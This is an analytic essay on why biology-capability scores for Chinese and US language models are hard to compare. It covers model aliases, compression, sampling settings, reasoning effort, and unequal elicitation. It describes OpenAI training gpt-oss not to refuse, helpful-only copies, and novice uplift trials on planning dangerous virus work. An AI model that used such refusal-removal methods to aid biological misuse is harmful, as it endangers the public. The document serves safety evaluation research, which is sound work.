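"DeepSeek-R1" can mean at least three things. DeepSeek released the original in January 2025 and an improved version, R1-0528, on May 28. It also published much smaller "distilled" models with R1 in their names, made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, and a distilled model that fits on a laptop would contain far less biological knowledge.

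Even the two full versions differ a good deal. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) gives scores for both, and CAISI measured both separately for a December 2025 evaluation of another model, Kimi K2 Thinking:

| Test | Tester | R1 | R1-0528 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | DeepSeek | 71.5 | 81.0 | +9.5 |
| GPQA | CAISI | 72.6 | 81.3 | +8.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | CAISI | 87.5 | 89.0 | +1.5 |
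| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | CAISI | 82.7 | 81.9 | −0.8 |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | CAISI | 16.7 | 35.5 | +18.8 |

On GPQA, DeepSeek's and CAISI's scores for the same version differ by no more than about a point, while the two versions score about nine points apart. Scores on broad knowledge tests barely changed between versions, so a version change matters more on tests that require reasoning. The VCT tests troubleshooting, so it is probably closer to GPQA, but neither organisation reports how the two versions compare on virology.

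The VCT paper appeared in April 2025, before R1-0528 existed, so the 38.6% that Remler quotes for DeepSeek-R1 is for the January model. Wallace and colleagues tested R1-0528, so combining the two results as evidence about "R1" would mix two models.

Moonshot's model names are at least as easy to confuse. Kimi K2, K2 Thinking, K2.5, K2.6 and K3 are all different models. K2 Thinking came out in November 2025 and scored 83.8 on GPQA in CAISI's test. K2.5, released in January 2026, accepts images and video, so it could attempt the whole VCT. Moonshot AI now also offers K2.7 Code and K3.1 Pro through its API. Two names can also refer to the same model, as with K2.7 Code and its "highspeed" version, which differ only in how fast they produce text.

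*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem in a biology test. The researchers, most of them at Peking University, gave 32 models 631 requests for protein sequences resembling known toxins, then used software to estimate how many of the resulting sequences looked both biologically plausible and toxic. They did no laboratory work and describe the result as a screening signal. The share of requests that produced such a sequence ranged from 0% to 50.7% across the models, and was 22.7% for a model they call "Kimi-k2".

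Quan and colleagues list a download name and release date for each DeepSeek and Qwen model, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 from December 1, 2025. For Kimi they give only the API name "kimi-k2" and the date they used it, March 20, 2026. K2 Thinking and K2.5 were out by then, and an older table from Moonshot AI refers to a "kimi-k2 series", so the name may have covered more than one model. They probably tested an ordinary K2 model without extended reasoning, but readers can't be sure which one.

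The researchers could have avoided this for Kimi by downloading the weights, which Moonshot publishes. Instead, they grouped Kimi and GLM-4.6 with closed models and used the API for both. The same problem affects several US models in the list, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose weights the researchers could not download.

Uncertainty about the model version could change the ranking. Quan and colleagues measured 24.4% for DeepSeek-V3 and 18.4% for the newer DeepSeek-V3.2. If two versions of Kimi K2 differed by as much, Kimi could rank above DeepSeek-V3 or below DeepSeek-V3.2, depending on which version was tested.

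### API names that move to new models

An API name, or alias, is a label that the company can point at new weights whenever it likes. A program written to call `deepseek-reasoner` in early 2025 would have reached seven different models by the spring of 2026 without any change to the program:

| From | Model behind `deepseek-reasoner` |
|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | R1 |
| May 28, 2025 | R1-0528 |
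| August 21, 2025 | V3.1, thinking mode |
| September 22, 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, thinking mode |
| September 29, 2025 | V3.2-Exp, thinking mode |
| December 1, 2025 | V3.2, thinking mode |
| April 24, 2026 | V4 Flash, thinking mode |

DeepSeek scheduled the alias to disappear on July 24, 2026. One of the seven models behind it, V3.1-Terminus, lasted a week. A study that gives only the alias could have tested any of the seven, so readers need the date of each test to identify the model from this list.

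DeepSeek has changed which models its more specific names point to, too. From April 2026, `deepseek-v4-flash` pointed to a preview of that model. On July 31 DeepSeek replaced the preview with a version that had the same architecture and size but new final training. Since September 10, requests under the old name have gone to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture and can read images. DeepSeek also gave V4.1 Flash a shorter name, `deepseek-flash`, and put an updated version behind it on October 17. DeepSeek reported that this update raised the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, from 36.8 to 42.6. A tester who used `deepseek-flash` in September and again in late October could mistake the effect of the update for random variation or the effect of a different prompt.

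The same happened with V4 Pro, which appears in several of the biology comparisons. DeepSeek (2026) moved it from preview to full release on August 13 without changing the model names. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 and Marshall and colleagues' BioTIER results both date from July, so their V4 Pro figures must come from the preview. Reflection AI's comparison includes V4.1 Flash, so at least part of it took place after September 10, and its "DeepSeek V4 Pro" could be either version. Reflection AI's 52% on the VCT and the BioTIER refusal rate may therefore come from different versions.

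Companies can also withdraw hosted versions. DeepSeek offered V3.2-Speciale through a temporary address for two weeks in December 2025, after which no one could repeat a test of that service. Using downloaded weights solves most of these problems, provided the tester records the exact revision, because a company can update the files without changing the download name.

### Compressed copies

A model's weights are numbers, and quantisation means storing them with fewer bits. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights, which take up about two terabytes at 16 bits each, one terabyte at eight bits and half a terabyte at four. The smaller copies need fewer chips, but each weight is less exact. In a simple four-bit scheme, a group of weights shares a step size $s$, and the computer replaces each weight $w$ with

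$$
\hat{w} = s \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right),
$$

where the rounded value has to be one of 16 whole numbers, for example from −8 to 7. With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. The error on one weight is at most half a step, but it passes through every layer of the model. It can tip a close choice between two words, and in a long chain of reasoning one different word can lead to a different answer.

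When compression changes a model's scores, it usually lowers them, so testing a heavily compressed copy would make a Chinese model look less capable than it is. The size of the loss depends on the model and the compression method, so it has to be measured.

The number of bits alone doesn't show whether a copy is degraded. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5*, which describes the copy the chip company hosts, states that the model uses "native" four-bit weights in groups of 32, so four bits is the normal form of K2.5. DeepSeek trained V3.1 in an eight-bit format (FP8), so an FP8 copy of that model is the original. The uncompressed version of GLM-5.2 uses 16 bits (FP16), so an FP8 copy of that model is compressed.

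CAISI ran a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 in FP8. CAISI's evidence that Z.ai serves the same version was an OpenRouter listing that gives the precision of Z.ai's service as FP8. Testing that copy is reasonable for measuring what most users of GLM-5.2 get. It is less suited to finding the most the model can do, since anyone with enough hardware can download and run the FP16 weights.

Reflection AI names one of its three graders as "GLM-5.2-FP8", a compressed 8-bit copy, but calls the model it tested "GLM-5.2". It may have used the compressed copy for both, or it may have tested the model at full precision and used the compressed copy only for grading. GLM-5.2 came first on the VCT-V2 text-only questions, so any compression can't have hurt it badly there. But if the tested copy was compressed, its 56.4% could be a few points lower than the full-precision model would score.

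### Differences between hosts

Besides the precision, a hosting company chooses the software that runs the model, the longest answer it allows, and which settings a user can change. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, lets users of DeepSeek-R1 set the temperature, top-p and a token limit. Temperature and top-p control how the model picks the next token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. AWS warns that the quality of R1's answers falls markedly beyond 8,192 tokens.

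Temperature 0 makes a model always choose its most likely next token. Testers often ask for it because it makes results easier to repeat, but the request has different effects on different services:

| Where the tester runs the model | Effect of asking for temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| Own copy of the weights | Applies |
| DeepSeek's API, thinking mode | The API accepts the request and ignores it |
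| Moonshot's API, Kimi K2.6 or K3 | The API returns an error |
| Tencent's cloud, DeepSeek V3.2 or V4 | Adjustable from 0 to 2, according to Tencent |

An error is more useful than a silently ignored setting, because the tester finds out. DeepSeek's API documentation page *Thinking Mode* explains that the API accepts a temperature setting so that existing software keeps working, but the setting has no effect. A tester who set the temperature to 0 there could therefore report a setting that the model never used. Tencent Cloud describes the temperature of the same DeepSeek models as "freely adjustable", so moving a test from one host to the other could change the answers even if the tester's code stayed the same.

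Moonshot created the Kimi Vendor Verifier to check whether other companies' hosts run its models properly. NVIDIA used it for K2.5 and reports benchmark scores, including 87.6 on GPQA-Diamond, from runs with reasoning on, a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. NVIDIA gives only one K2.5 score per benchmark, without separate scores for its own host and Moonshot's, so the results don't show how far the two services differ. They also include no test of hazardous biology or chemistry.

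According to Moonshot's documentation, Kimi K3 always reasons before answering. This complicates Agarwal's comparison of two K3 hosts, because Agarwal tested Together's copy with reasoning off, which was not an option on Moonshot's own service.

### Temperature and top-p

A language model writes one token at a time. For each possible next token $i$ it calculates a score $z_i$, and the temperature $T$ turns these scores into probabilities:

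$$
p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.
$$

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the best-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. Suppose a model is completing "The bread needs more" and gives "time" a score of 2, "salt" a score of 1 and "flour" a score of 0:

| Temperature | "time" | "salt" | "flour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 96% | 3% | 0.1% |
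| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A top-p of 0.95 then keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95% and drops the rest. In the example, it would drop "flour" at a temperature of 0.6 but keep it at 1.0, where "time" and "salt" together reach only 91%.

The number a tester types is not always the number the model uses. In its model card for V3-0324, the March 2025 version of V3, DeepSeek explains that many users leave the API temperature at its default of 1.0, although 0.3 suits the model better. Its API therefore converts the value. For settings between 0 and 1, the rule is

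$$
T_{\text{model}} = 0.3 \times T_{\text{API}}.
$$

A tester who sets the temperature to 1.0 in the API gets 0.3, while one who sets it to 1.0 when running the downloaded weights gets 1.0. In the bread example, the first tester would see "time" in 96% of samples and the second in 67%. Someone who read that 0.3 was the right value and entered it in the API would get 0.09. The rule applies to that model, and there is no reason to assume that later DeepSeek models follow it, especially now that the API ignores temperature in thinking mode.

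A tester's top-p setting can also be ignored or changed. According to DeepSeek, its current Flash model uses the tester's top-p only in thinking mode, and raises any value below 0.95 to 0.95, while V4 Pro uses the tester's value only when thinking is off.

Sampling settings affect the error bars as well as the score. At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so repeating the test adds almost no information. Quan and colleagues used temperature 0 wherever they could and sent each request to each model once. Reflection AI used each developer's recommended settings and ran every test three times, which captures some of the variation a normal user would see.

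Using the same temperature for every model is simple to describe and easy for others to repeat. But developers tune their models for particular settings, and Moonshot fixes K3 at 1.0, so running every model at 0 can put some of them outside the conditions they were built for. Recommended settings are better for comparing a Chinese model with a US system card, since a US developer is unlikely to have tested its own model at settings it advises customers against.

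### Reasoning effort and token limits

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The user can often choose how much reasoning the model does, and this setting, called reasoning effort, probably affects results on difficult questions more than temperature does.

DeepSeek's documentation for V4 shows that the effort a tester requests can differ from the effort the model applies. This was the conversion before an update that DeepSeek planned for early August 2026:

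| Requested effort | V4 Flash applied | V4 Pro applied |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | high |
| high | high | high |
| xhigh | high | max |
| max | max | max |

A tester who compared V4 Pro at low and high effort would have found no difference and might have concluded that effort doesn't matter. The "xhigh" label can also mislead testers, because OpenAI uses it for some of its models. Copying it from a GPT test into a DeepSeek test gave maximum effort on V4 Pro but one level below maximum on V4 Flash.

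Default reasoning effort also differs between models. Kimi K3 defaults to its maximum, while DeepSeek V4 defaults to "high", which is below its maximum, so a test that left both at their defaults would put V4 at a disadvantage. Reflection AI avoided this by using the highest effort available for every model, and CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 with maximum thinking.

The token limit is the most a model can write, usually including its reasoning as well as its answer. Reflection AI allowed 65,536 tokens, while Quan and colleagues allowed 2,048, or about three pages of text, for the models they ran themselves. A model that reasons at length can reach the lower limit before it answers.

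| | Quan and colleagues | CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Reflection AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 where adjustable | Developer's recommendation | Developer's recommendation |
| Reasoning effort | Default | Maximum | Highest available |
| Output limit | 2,048 tokens for models they ran themselves | Developer's recommendation | 65,536 tokens |

The short limit may have distorted some of Quan and colleagues' results. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before it answers, produced a sequence of usable length for only 7.1% of the requests. Yet those sequences had the highest average score of all 32 models on the structure-prediction software's confidence measure. This is what one would expect if a capable model usually reached the limit before finishing its answer. The three Qwen3 models, which also reason by default, produced usable sequences for 7.8% to 24.9% of the requests.

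Other results weaken the case that the output limit caused QwQ's low rate. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons at length, but it produced usable sequences as often as DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't (71.9% for both). Some models that answer directly did worse than QwQ, such as Qwen2.5-7B at 1.0%. Quan and colleagues attribute low rates to limited biological ability, which is probably right for small models like Qwen2.5-7B. Rerunning QwQ with a longer limit would show whether that also explains its low rate.

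The limit also makes the comparison between Chinese models uneven. The researchers applied it to the DeepSeek and Qwen weights, which they ran themselves, but used Kimi and GLM-4.6 through an API with its default settings. If Kimi's API allowed longer answers, that could explain some of Kimi's 4.3-point lead over DeepSeek-V3.2.

### System prompts and answer formats

A system prompt gives a model instructions before the user's question. The DeepSeek app's prompt identified the model as DeepSeek Chat and gave the date, according to the V3-0324 model card. Quan and colleagues added no system prompt to the models they reached through APIs, while CAISI used the one Z.ai recommends. Such short prompts probably have little effect on biology scores, though they could affect refusals.

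On November 13, 2026, DeepSeek added an optional safety check to its Flash model's API. The check reviews both the request and the answer, and returns a refusal marker when it finds a risk. Testers now have to report whether the check was on, as well as which service they used.

The choice of prompt can change a model's scores and ranking. CAISI's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without Z.ai's prompt, but CAISI doesn't say whether the drop applied only to GLM-5.2 or to every model in the comparison. On one of the tests, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8%, second of the five models in CAISI's results. If the drop applied only to GLM-5.2, losing five points would have put it last.

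The mathematics result doesn't justify subtracting 5–10% from a biology score. The mathematics problems need one exact answer, which a grader can easily miss if the model buries it in a long explanation. VCT questions already tell the model how to write its answer, so there is less for an extra prompt to fix. Reflection AI ran each model in only one configuration, so it's impossible to tell from its biology scores how much the settings affected them. A direct test would put the same virology questions to the same weights twice, once at temperature 0 with a 2,048-token limit and once with the recommended settings and maximum effort.

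### Reproducing the developer's scores

Outside testers can check their set-up by running tests for which the developer has published results. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2 to rule out configuration errors and confirm that FP8 compression had not significantly reduced performance. It reproduced Z.ai's reported results on GPQA-Diamond and on the 2026 edition of AIME, a US mathematics competition.

The check is good at catching serious mistakes, because a wrong prompt format, a broken copy or a short token limit would probably have cost GLM-5.2 many points on both tests. It is less likely to catch small losses. A two-point drop on GPQA-Diamond is four questions, which could easily be chance. GLM-5.2 also scored above 90%, and a slightly weakened copy might still get the easier questions right.

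If Z.ai obtained its published scores with FP16 weights, CAISI's match is evidence that the FP8 copy performs nearly as well. If Z.ai also used FP8, the match shows that CAISI set up the model correctly but doesn't measure any loss in performance from compression. CAISI could have measured that by running the FP8 and FP16 copies itself on the same questions.

The Chinese companies don't appear to have published any biology scores for an outsider to reproduce, but two outsiders can compare their results with each other. Anyone with access to VCT-V2 could run GLM-5.2 on the 107 text-only questions and compare the score with Reflection AI's 56.4%. Random variation between runs should account for no more than a few points, so a gap of ten points would mean the two testers had used different weights, precision, settings or scoring.

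## Unequal effort to draw out what a model can do

US developers and the testers they invite usually put more work into elicitation, or drawing out what a model can do, than outsiders do with Chinese models. GLM-5.2's VCT score, for example, comes from written questions that the model answers in one attempt, without tools. The same model might do better with a web browser, several attempts or a virologist steering the conversation, so two outsiders could agree on the score and both underestimate the model.

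*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do applies only to the configuration tested unless it also states how the testers elicited the result. It cites earlier METR work on agent tasks, in which changing how the model was elicited affected results much more than switching to another version of the model. Elicitation probably matters less on a written biology test, where tools and extra steps are less useful.

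### Methods from cheapest to most expensive

Testers can use these methods, roughly in order of cost:

- a single question, which the model answers once without tools
- repeated tries at the same question or task
- tools, such as web search or a place to run code
- an agent framework, meaning software that lets the model plan, use tools, read the results and continue for many steps
- long conversations between the model and specialists
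- further training on the subject of the test
- trials in which people carry out a task with the model's help

Unlike the other tests, human trials measure what people achieve with a model, so their results depend on the participants' skill and patience as well as on the model.

The table shows how far testers have gone with US and Chinese models in biology:

| Method | US models | Chinese models |
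|---|---|---|
| Single questions | SecureBio: GPT-5.5, ten or more runs | Reflection AI: eight models, three runs |
| Agent tasks | SecureBio: GPT-5.5, 12 kinds of task | Reflection AI: eight models, two kinds of task |
| Conversations with biologists | SecureBio: GPT-5.5, about 22 hours | None reported by CAISI or Reflection AI |
| Further training | Wallace and colleagues: gpt-oss | None, but Wallace and colleagues tested a search product as a stand-in |
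| Trials with participants | Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview, two trials | Reflection AI: Kimi K3, ten novices |

### Repeated tries

Running a test ten times instead of three doesn't draw more out of a model. SecureBio and Reflection AI both average over their runs, so extra runs make the average steadier but not higher. Repeated tries raise the score only if the tester keeps the best one. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ tries is

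$$
1-(1-p)^k.
$$

A model that succeeds on 30% of tries would have a 66% chance of solving the task at least once in three tries, and a 97% chance in ten.

Scoring a model by its best attempt instead of its average can also change its ranking. On one of SecureBio's DNA-design tasks, Reflection AI's Beam averaged 27.9% over its attempts and came eleventh of 13 models. Kimi K3 had the highest average, at 46.2%. When Reflection AI kept the best of three attempts for each target, Beam scored 51.6% and came fifth.

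Which figure is more informative depends on whether a user could tell a good attempt from a bad one. That is easy if a computer program can check the result, but someone who gets five different answers about a failed experiment may not know which to trust. Wallace and colleagues gave the same question to several copies of gpt-oss and took the most common answer, which requires no checking. This didn't improve its scores on the two biology tests where they tried it.

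### Tools and agent frameworks

SecureBio and Reflection AI ran their DNA-design tasks with ReAct, a general-purpose agent built into the Inspect AI testing software. CAISI used the same agent to test GLM-5.2 on software and most cyber tasks, but its biology test had only single questions. Using the same agent for every model may still favour some of them, because developers probably train their models to work well in their own agent software, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code.

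OpenAI helps outside testers use its software. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.5, METR (2026) received a helpful-only copy of the model, access to its unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex. SecureBio ran knowledge tests on the same model with and without Codex. On World-Class Biology the model scored about 68% either way, which suggests that a framework like Codex matters little when a test consists only of questions.

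The framework can help more on agent tasks. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology but sometimes lost marks through simple mistakes, such as submitting a Python script with bad indentation. A framework that checked the script before submission would probably have recovered some of those marks. Beam also timed out twice on another DNA-design task after repeatedly sending its tools the wrong inputs.

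LatchBio names both the model and the agent framework for each score on its biosecurity benchmark. Across 22 combinations, the pass rate ranged from 25.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna with the PI framework to 50.3% for Opus 5 with Claude Code. Those two combinations differ in both model and framework, so the 25-point gap doesn't show which matters more. Still, it is a reason not to attribute the whole difference in scores to the models when a Chinese model is tested with a general-purpose agent and a US model with its developer's software.

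In software engineering, CAISI's scores on a public test called SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores. CAISI thinks the likely causes are its system prompt, agent software and limit on how much text a model can process. Under those conditions, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. Comparing those two scores is reasonable, but comparing GLM-5.2's 75.3% with Anthropic's own figure for Opus 4.8 would probably exaggerate the gap.

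### Expert time and early access

SecureBio had two pre-release copies of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. It ran automated tests, and three of its staff also talked with the copies for about 22 hours in total. All three have PhDs, and together they had 36 years of laboratory experience in virology and microbiology.

These conversations revealed strengths and weaknesses that a benchmark would miss. When one expert gave the model a set of samples and a research aim, its proposed experiments largely matched a real follow-up study that was not yet published. It also misread a paper and defended the mistake until the expert pointed it out. SecureBio did not score the conversations, so they can't go into a table beside a Chinese model's results.

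Even this effort did not find the limit of GPT-5.5's knowledge. The model's trained refusals were still in place and got in the way in two of the three experts' own fields. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio's experts talked to the helpful-only copy instead. SecureBio also ran both versions on a DNA-design task. The version OpenAI planned to launch refused outright, while the helpful-only copy beat every model SecureBio had tested. OpenAI also suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, though SecureBio kept control of its methods.

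Early access also comes with conditions. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. Outsiders who download Chinese weights don't need such approval, but they also don't get private advice from the developer.

US system cards also include expert red-teaming and uplift trials. Anthropic's February 2026 card lists two biology uplift trials, expert red-teaming and a separate round of biological red-teaming with CAISI. CAISI has therefore examined a US model's biological capabilities in more depth than it reports for GLM-5.2.

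Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview includes two more trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, the control group in the virology trial averaged 0.27 on a fractional score, while participants using Mythos Preview as an agent averaged 0.68. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6. The trial therefore compares the two models with each other and with the control group. No published trial of a Chinese model in this comparison has a control group.

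System-card tests can also fail to draw out a model's best performance. For an RNA design task, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 two hours of tool use, a graphics chip and one million tokens, while human participants had up to three hours. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that people had two to ten times the model's resources. If so, Anthropic may have underestimated how well the model performs relative to specialists.

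Readers often can't judge how hard a developer tried to draw out a model's abilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. None fully described its elicitation. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, published guidance for third-party evaluators that covers elicitation. Shared guidance could make outside tests more consistent with one another, but it can't give outsiders the access that SecureBio and METR had.

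### OpenAI's extra training of gpt-oss

The best-documented case of unequal effort is OpenAI's August 2025 study of its open-weight model gpt-oss. The models tested are now more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to today's models, but the study's design still shows how extra training can affect a comparison.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues studied how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker had its own experts and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Using OpenAI's most effective internal training methods, they trained the model further in biology, improved its use of a web browser and trained it not to refuse.

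The researchers compared the result with helpful-only o3 and with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which got no extra training.

| Test | Compared with Chinese models | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge | About level with Kimi K2 | 1 point higher |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Lower |
| Long written questions on biological threats | Within noise of all three | Lower |
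| Troubleshooting of unpublished protocols | Clearly above all three | Lower |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing | About level |

SecureBio did not test Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking because they came out after its work had finished. The original gpt-oss also beat the Chinese models on the troubleshooting test, so extra training can't fully explain gpt-oss's lead there.

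Similar training might have erased a lead of only three to five points. Most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from using a browser and no longer refusing. Its refusals had been frequent only on the long written questions, so the browser probably mattered more on the other tests. DeepSeek R1-0528 had a browser in SecureBio's tests, but no one had trained it to use one as OpenAI had trained gpt-oss.

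To estimate what an improved Chinese model might do, Wallace and colleagues also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product from a US company. Press coverage and posts by Perplexity's chief executive implied that it ran on DeepSeek-R1 with web search and perhaps further training. It is an imperfect stand-in because the cited evidence, from January and February 2025, must refer to the original R1 rather than R1-0528, and because Perplexity built the product to research topics online for its customers. Its scores could show what one company had done with R1, but not the most that a determined team could do.

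The unequal treatment suited OpenAI's purpose, which was to find out whether releasing gpt-oss would add to the danger from models that anyone could already download. OpenAI trained its own model harder than the rival models, which tends to exaggerate what gpt-oss would add, so the finding that it added little is cautious. The same design is less useful for judging how close DeepSeek was to o3.

Wallace and colleagues say they lacked the capacity to give every comparison model the same training. A non-profit or university group would find this even harder, which probably explains why outsiders rarely try. Even gpt-oss may be capable of more than the tests showed, since the researchers used fairly small training sets and simple tools.

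### Beam against Kimi K3

Reflection AI ran a trial to see whether Beam would help novices more than Kimi K3. Ten people used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3 at its maximum reasoning effort. None of them had a background in science or technology or any education beyond undergraduate level, and none knew which model they were using.

Each person had five hours to write a plan for laboratory work on a dangerous virus, relying only on the assigned model. Nobody carried out the plans. An expert graded them against 14 weighted requirements. The rubric left out several key requirements so that it could not help an attacker.

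| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Highest score | About 4 | 56 |

The mean score for Kimi K3 is more than 16 times Beam's, but one participant's 56 points account for about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Without that person, the Kimi group's mean would be about 1.1, and the two groups would have looked about equal.

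Seventeen of the 20 people scored zero, so the comparison depends on the other three. Chance alone would put at least two of those three in the Kimi group half the time. If 20% of novices would score above zero with Kimi K3 and 10% with Beam, Reflection AI would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The score of 56 might be the most important result in the trial, or it might only reflect an unusually capable or persistent participant. One high score among ten people is compatible with a true rate of such scores anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. A developer worried about rare but serious misuse would want to know where in that range the rate falls, and average scores don't show it.

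Even a larger trial of this kind would not cleanly rank the models by knowledge. On BioTIER, Beam refuses dangerous biology requests much more often than Kimi K3 does, so some Beam users may have scored zero because the model refused their requests. Novices may also get less out of a model than a specialist could.

Reflection AI calls the result evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam in this setting, but acknowledges that it isn't statistically significant. It says the trial supports only the conclusion that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons. That conclusion may be right, but the trial is weak evidence for it because there was no control group without a model. Almost everyone also scored zero, so the trial can't distinguish a useless model from one that helps a little.

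### Open weights and lower bounds

If a US developer tried harder to draw out its model's abilities, the model's score is closer to the most it can do. For an open-weight model, though, that maximum matters more than the score at release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that evaluators should judge such a model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do through further training. It would let developers of closed models rely on the refusals and monitoring in the deployed system. An open-weight model should therefore count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower measured capability than a closed one.

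If this argument is right, outside scores for Chinese models are lower bounds on what the models can do. Anyone who has GLM-5.2's weights can connect the model to better tools or train it further, and Z.ai can't take the weights back. CAISI treats its safeguard results as lower bounds for a similar reason.

But a lower bound doesn't show how much higher the true figure is. The gpt-oss study suggests that the gap can be modest. Even after OpenAI's extra training, gpt-oss stayed below o3 on most of OpenAI's own biology tests. Wallace and colleagues had expected targeted improvements rather than a dramatic jump, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively. Recent Chinese models with similar training may also have limited room to improve, while a model whose developer stopped training it earlier could gain much more.

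Leaked questions or a lucky run can push an outside score above what the model can reliably do, so not every outside score is a lower bound. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight models could together reach a dangerous level even if each release adds little to the one before it.

An open-weight model's score can also go out of date as elicitation improves, even though its weights stay the same. DeepSeek-R1's VCT score, for instance, dates from April 2025. Rerunning the same weights on the same questions with a browser and a 2026 agent framework would show how much the improved elicitation alone adds to the score.

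## Side-by-side tests and a worked comparison with GPT-5.5

A single tester can remove most of these mismatches by testing Chinese and US models with the same questions, grader and agent software. Several groups have done this in biology. Their results are easier to interpret than a comparison of a system card with an outside report, but most still leave some difference uncontrolled, usually how often each model refuses or how much effort it puts into an answer.

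### Chinese and US models under one protocol

SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 is one of the better-controlled comparisons. In April 2026, SecureBio ran OpenAI's pre-release checkpoint on its four question tests and compared the scores with those of leading closed and open-weight models. No open-weight model beat GPT-5.5 on any of the four. SecureBio also corrected for refusals, so the other models lost no marks for declining to answer. The report is good evidence that the US led on these tests in April, but it can't show how GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 compares with GPT-5.5, because Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July.

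*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*, published in 2026, found that the model had dual-use capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but refused less often. Moonshot released K2.5 in January, about a month after GPT-5.2 came out, so at face value the Chinese model was barely behind. The difference in refusals makes the similar results harder to interpret, because GPT-5.2 may be more capable than its score shows if refusals count as wrong answers.

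SaferAI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had a more severe version of this problem. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the two US models on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

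The Next Web relies on reporting by TechCrunch and gives no biology scores, so readers cannot tell whether "a few months" reflects a gap of two points or ten, or whether the biology gap is as large as the cyber gap. The headline also overstates the article's claim, since a model that is a few months behind has not caught up.

GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks but refused a third of the dangerous requests in BioTIER. The two tests probably measure different things, since SaferAI's dual-use tasks also have legitimate purposes. CAISI found a similar split in its cyber tests between openly malicious questions and agent tasks.

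A tester who treats every model identically can still get different results from one week to the next, because US companies keep adjusting their filters. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular reruns of the test. On October 29, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless and borderline biology prompts. A week later it answered 56.7%, about 28 more of the 144 prompts, while still refusing almost all the dangerous ones. Over about a month, Grok 4.7's refusal rate on dangerous requests fell from 88.5% to around 80%. SecureBio traced both changes to blocks by the companies' APIs. A side-by-side test needs to run the hosted models on dates close together and publish those dates.

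Two smaller comparisons include newer models. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench leaderboard* ranks US and Chinese models on a biology test in which they typically work for several minutes on each task:

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.11% | 8.30 million | 18 min 6 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.26% | 0.46 million | 4 min 46 s |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 75.56% | 1.60 million | 5 min 11 s |
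| Kimi K3 | 72.59% | 1.60 million | 4 min 55 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.11% | Not given | 18 min 18 s |

Kimi K3 ranks just above GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.5. The scores on the leaderboard are all multiples of 1/270, which would fit 90 questions asked three times each. If so, Kimi K3 leads by four correct answers out of 270 attempts, and the standard error of each score is nearly five points. GPT-6 Astra leads Kimi K3 by 18 correct answers, or 6.7 points, which is about one standard error of the difference between two such scores. The models also differed widely in token use. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used 18 times as many tokens per task as GPT-6 Astra and scored less than two points higher.

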